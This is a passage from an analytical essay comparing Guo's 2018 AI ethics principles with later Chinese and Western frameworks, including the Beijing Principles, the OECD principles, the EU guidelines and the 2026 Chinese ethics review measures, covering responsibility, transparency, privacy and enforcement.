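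In Guo's view, people and algorithms act together in both cases, which makes it less clear who is acting and who is responsible. His 2018 list of responsible parties covers part of the problem. If a shopping agent orders ten televisions instead of one, the law could divide the loss between the user who gave the instruction and the company that built the agent. But Amazon neither made nor chose the agent, so it fits none of the roles on the list. It also has its own interests, such as deciding which software may enter its site.

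Guo told the interviewer that many AI principles address specific issues but overlook broader ones. The same agent could browse a shop, trade in a financial market or handle a customer's complaint, so solving one dispute may not address the larger change. He recommended starting from human flourishing and the "Delta framework", which he did not explain in the interview. His criticism applies more to the way his book takes up applications one at a time than to his own two principles, which are very general.

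Guo compared the present with the time of Yan Fu, who translated John Stuart Mill into Chinese and had to coin a term for the boundary between the individual and the collective. He thinks law needs a similar renewal now that "not all actors are human". Zhang, Zhang and Tan, who are more conservative on this question, argue that responsibility requires free will, which AI lacks, so the law should treat AI as a tool.

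The two positions are compatible if Guo means only that software now does things that people used to do. A company can be liable for an agent's purchases without the agent having any duties of its own. The positions conflict if the law treats the agent itself as responsible, which Guo did not propose in the interview. Courts also have to settle specific disputes, and a judge cannot work out from a theory of human flourishing who pays for nine unwanted televisions. In July 2026 China introduced separate measures on AI ethics, AI agents and humanlike AI. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes them as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules.

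## Comparison with other Chinese and Western principles

Guo's section of the 2018 white paper was an early principle set, a short public list of values for AI developers, users or governments to follow. By late 2021, Zhang, Zhang and Tan had counted more than 40 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide.

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, released the 15 *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. A national expert committee issued eight Governance Principles in June, which are available in English in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The same committee's *Ethical Norms for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains six basic norms and 18 more specific ones.

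In April 2026 ten Chinese government departments issued measures on the ethical review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them in full. In May a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, described the guidelines in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) and translated the committee's summary in *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

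The oldest Western set considered here is the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 from a 2017 conference in California. The engineering association IEEE followed with Ethically Aligned Design, which has eight general principles. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles the same year and revised them in 2024.

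| Text | Main goal | Who is responsible | Transparency and privacy | Individual or collective | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, 2018 white paper | Human welfare | Developers, manufacturers, service providers, end users | Reasons for each decision; limits on data use even with consent | Human rights and maximum benefit, unranked | None |
| Beijing Principles, 2019 | Benefit to humanity and nature | Developers for risks, users for proper use | Transparency as part of design; informed consent | Overall interests of mankind, with respect for rights | None |
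| Governance Principles, 2019 | Common well-being of humanity | Developers, users, beneficiaries | Gradual improvement; right to know and choose | Human rights and societal security together | None |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Human well-being | Humans ultimately, with duties at each stage | Users must know that a product uses AI; consent | Public interest first, with respect for human rights | None stated |
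| Review measures, 2026 | Human well-being | Organisations that develop AI | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks; privacy safeguards | Risks weighed against benefits | Approval, suspension, penalties under other laws |
| Guidelines 1.0, 2026 | Common well-being of humanity | Developers, service providers, users | Traceability; minimal data collection | National interest and social order first | Voluntary |
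| Asilomar, 2017 | Beneficial intelligence | Designers and builders | Causes of harm can be found; people control their data | Personal liberty and common good, unranked | None |
| IEEE | Human rights and well-being | Creators and operators | Reasons can be discovered; people control their data | Human rights first | Voluntary |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Lawful, ethical and robust AI | Developers and those who deploy AI | Traceability and explanation; privacy as a right | Individual rights as the foundation | Voluntary |
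| OECD, revised 2024 | Trustworthy AI that benefits people and the planet | Everyone involved, according to role | People can understand and challenge results; privacy as a right | Human rights and democratic values | Not legally binding |

### Responsibility, transparency and privacy

The frameworks' main goals are so similar that Guo's first principle hardly distinguishes his from the others. They differ more over responsibility. The *Asilomar AI Principles* mention only designers and builders, while Guo's list extends to end users. The Ethical Norms add that humans always bear final responsibility, so a company cannot blame its software.

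The 2026 guidelines give ordinary users duties. Jiang and Shi (2026) report in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* that users should limit their use of AI and avoid becoming addicted or letting it replace human relationships. This is sensible advice, but a company could use it to blame a lonely customer for depending on a chatbot it designed to hold people's attention. The guidelines reduce this danger by giving companies duties too. According to SESEC's translation, service providers should guarantee the right to opt out, and developers should not pursue performance measures alone.

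Guo went further on transparency than most later Chinese texts by demanding the reasons behind each decision. In the Governance Principles, the committee asked only that systems keep improving their transparency and gradually become open to audit. Neural networks can meet this standard more easily than Guo's, but it gives developers no deadline.

Guo left open whether a rejected university applicant is entitled to an explanation. Under the OECD principles, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge the result. For AI used in courts, the Asilomar principles are different in that a competent human authority should be able to check the system's explanation.

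Guo's privacy proposals were also unusually ambitious because they did not rely on consent alone. The Chinese sets of principles from 2019 and 2021 rely heavily on consent, and none of them mentions inferences from data, which worried Guo. The Ethical Norms also require data processing to be necessary, and under the 2026 guidelines, service providers should collect as little data as possible. Both rules limit a company even when a customer has consented, which was Guo's aim.

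### Two principles or eight

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 documents, including the 2018 white paper, under eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. It found fairness in all 36, including the white paper, although Guo never made fairness a separate principle and discussed it through the example of university admissions.

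Most of the other themes are also in Guo's text. Accountability and transparency come under responsibility, and human values come under human interests, while safety and privacy have their own passages. The exception is human control. He wanted someone to supervise algorithms, but he did not ask that a person be able to overrule a system or refuse to interact with it. His safety argument relied on giving the system suitable goals at the start.

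Other sets of principles had already included human control of AI. One of the Asilomar principles is that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. The Ethical Norms later gave people the right to decline an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system. Guo's approach is weakest when a system's original goals turn out to be wrong, and these rights would help in that case.

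Having only two principles makes it easier to see how the parts relate. Human welfare is the purpose, responsibility is a way of securing it, and transparency matters partly because it helps to identify who is responsible. A list of eight puts purposes and methods on the same level. The Governance Principles, for example, include both fairness, which people want for its own sake, and agile governance, which is a way of making rules.

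A short list also makes subjects easier to overlook. A university could report that its admissions model saves staff time and that a named manager is responsible for it, and believe it had satisfied both of Guo's principles. If fairness were a separate heading, the university would have to write something under it. The Beijing principles also have headings for employment and for long-term risks from superintelligence. The principle of human welfare covers both, but a developer who starts from such a general principle may not think of either.

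A longer list of principles does not resolve conflicts between them any better than a shorter one. For example, a bank that explains exactly how its fraud detection works may help criminals avoid it. Transparency and security conflict here whether a framework lists them separately among eight principles or includes them under two broader ones. In either case, the bank still needs a rule for deciding how much to disclose and to whom.

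The number of principles in the white paper depends on how they are grouped. MERICS counted three because it treated the consistency of rights and responsibilities as a separate principle, although Guo had made it part of responsibility. Keyword comparisons have a related problem. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, by Zeng Yi and colleagues, analysed the wording of more than 20 proposals in 2018. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reports that the shared keywords included privacy, security, transparency, accountability and fairness.

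Searching for only one of these words could give a misleading picture of Guo's views. In Ding's translated excerpts from the white paper, "fair" appears only in a passage about competition between technology companies, while a search for "bias" or "discrimination" would find the admissions example.

### Harmony and human rights

The texts give some support to the common view that Chinese principles emphasise harmony and the collective, while Western ones emphasise individual rights. The white paper does not fit this view well, because Guo listed respect for human rights under his first principle and did not mention harmony in the ethics passage.

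Like Guo, other Chinese drafters mentioned rights. The Beijing principles call for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, and both the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms refer to human rights. Western sets of principles also include collective aims. The Asilomar principles include shared prosperity and the common good, and the EU expert group made the well-being of society and the environment one of its seven requirements.

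The word "harmony" appears more often in the Chinese sets and has several meanings. In the Beijing principles, it introduces a call for international cooperation and for avoiding a malicious AI race. In the Governance Principles, it refers to relations between humans and machines. MERICS connects that idea to Zeng's work on Chinese philosophy and, more tentatively, to a government wish to prepare people for more monitoring. The second interpretation depends on reading the principles alongside the State Council's 2017 AI plan, because the principles do not mention monitoring.

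Chinese and Western principles differ more clearly in how they handle conflicts between rights and collective aims. The Ethical Norms include an instruction to respect human rights, immediately followed by one to put the public interest first. SESEC found that the 2026 guidelines rank national interest and social order above individual well-being. The EU expert group started from fundamental rights, and the OECD added democratic values, which the Chinese sets of principles from 2018 to 2021 do not mention.

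Suppose a city wants to scan the face of every metro passenger to catch a few thieves. Someone who starts from fundamental rights would ask the city to justify the intrusion and show that ordinary policing is not enough. Someone who puts the public interest first could begin by asking how much crime the cameras would prevent. Both might reject the plan if the benefit were small, but if the cameras worked well, the first person would give more weight to passengers' privacy. Guo does not rank his aims, so his framework leaves open how much weight privacy should get.

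Translation can affect the comparison too. Geopolitechs translates the 2026 measures as requiring organisations to respect "life and rights", which sounds like a commitment to rights in general. The general research rules of 2023 contain a similar phrase, 尊重生命权利, which more naturally means respecting the right to life, and SESEC translated the corresponding principle in the 2026 guidelines that way. If the measures use the same Chinese phrase, their commitment is narrower than the English suggests.

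The Ethical Norms go further on government power than Guo, who only briefly warns about officials misusing data. The committee told those who manage AI to define the limits of their authority, protect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and not misuse power. But it gave citizens no way to enforce these duties, and CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the document specifies no enforcement method or punishment.

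Western principles are usually just as voluntary. If a company violates a European's privacy, that person relies on data protection law and the courts, not on the expert group's guidelines. The practical difference between China and Europe therefore comes more from what courts can make governments do than from how the principles are worded.

### What the 2026 review measures require

Of these Chinese documents, only the review measures back their principles with a detailed procedure. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health. Following Article 4 of the *Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology* (2023), they require an organisation working on AI to have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive fields. An organisation without a suitable committee can commission a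 specialised service centre for the review. This duty is narrower than Geopolitechs suggests in its commentary, which describes committees as compulsory for every university, research institute and company that develops AI.

The head of a project submits a plan describing the project's algorithms, data sources, tests and expected uses, along with an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend the review meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.

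Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, with more specific questions under each. For fairness, they ask whether the choice of training data is reasonable and what the developers have done to prevent discrimination. For accountability, they check whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage.

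These questions would improve the review of Guo's admissions model. A committee examining the training data would have good reason to ask how the university made its earlier decisions. But the measures concern research and development, so they do not clearly apply to a university that buys a finished model and uses it badly, or to a police force that buys face recognition software.

The committee normally checks each approved project at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop the work if the risks change. A provincial authority or central government department also organises a second review by outside experts for three kinds of project: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. Committees normally check these projects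 every six months.

A new algorithm for recommending news would probably need the second review because it can influence public opinion. However, Article 26 allows a project to skip this review if the algorithm is already subject to registration or approval rules that include ethical requirements. According to the industry ministry's explanation of the measures (2026), the exemption reduces the burden on companies. But outside experts may never review some of the systems with the largest audiences, so how closely those systems are scrutinized depends on how seriously the registration authority takes ethics.

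The measures set no fines of their own, but authorities can punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research. The head of a project can appeal against a committee's decision within three working days. The measures give no such right to people the system may harm, though these people can report violations through channels that organisations and authorities must set up.

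Independence is another weak point. Organisations must ensure that their committees can work independently, yet a company's committee still reviews the company's own projects. Service centres are more independent, and the same centre is not allowed to carry out both the first and second reviews of a project. But the centres may still want repeat business from the companies that commission them.

In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme to work out how to apply the measures, as Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). It began in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. The guidelines published the same month create no new rules, according to SESEC, but cover the use of AI as well as its development. They address unfair algorithmic pricing and the protection of children, older people and people with disabilities.

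### Guo's influence on later Chinese texts

The clearest evidence of Guo's influence is in academic work. Zhang, Zhang and Tan began their 2021 survey of Chinese ethics guidelines with the white paper's two principles and cited Guo's book in support of ethics committees. Wu, Huang and Gong cited the 2019 risk report that Guo led as an example of work on standards, but they used the Beijing and national sets for Chinese ethical principles and did not mention Guo's two principles.

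Guo's influence on official rules is harder to establish. The logs, reviews and ethics committees in the 2026 measures all closely resemble what he had proposed. The Ethical Norms refer to the fundamental interests of humanity, which is close to the later name of his first principle.

None of this shows that the drafters took their ideas from Guo. The phrase about fundamental interests was already common in Chinese politics, and medicine had ethics committees long before AI companies did. In Article 1 of the measures, the departments name a law on scientific progress, a 2022 policy on research ethics and the 2023 review rules as their basis, and they mention neither Guo nor the white paper.

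The wording of the principles also suggests a different origin. The 2023 review rules list human well-being, the right to life, fairness, risk control and openness, in that order. The 2026 measures repeat these five and add privacy and controllability. The 2026 guidelines repeat all seven in the same order, then add agile governance and shared benefits, both of which were among the 2019 Governance Principles. Responsibility, half of Guo's framework, is not a separate principle in any of the three lists from 2023 and 2026, although accountability is one of the six subjects of review under the 2026 measures.

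Zeng, the lead drafter of the earlier Beijing principles, had already compared more than 20 proposals from around the world, so a similarity to any one of them is weak evidence of borrowing. According to MERICS, Zeng also sat on the national committee that issued the Governance Principles a few weeks later, which is a more direct link between those two sets than any known link to Guo.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which compiled the white paper, also helped to draft the 2026 guidelines, alongside Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, according to Jiang and Shi. Guo's ideas could have reached the later drafters through the institute's staff or the standards group for which he led research. Confirming this would require drafting records or a participant's account.
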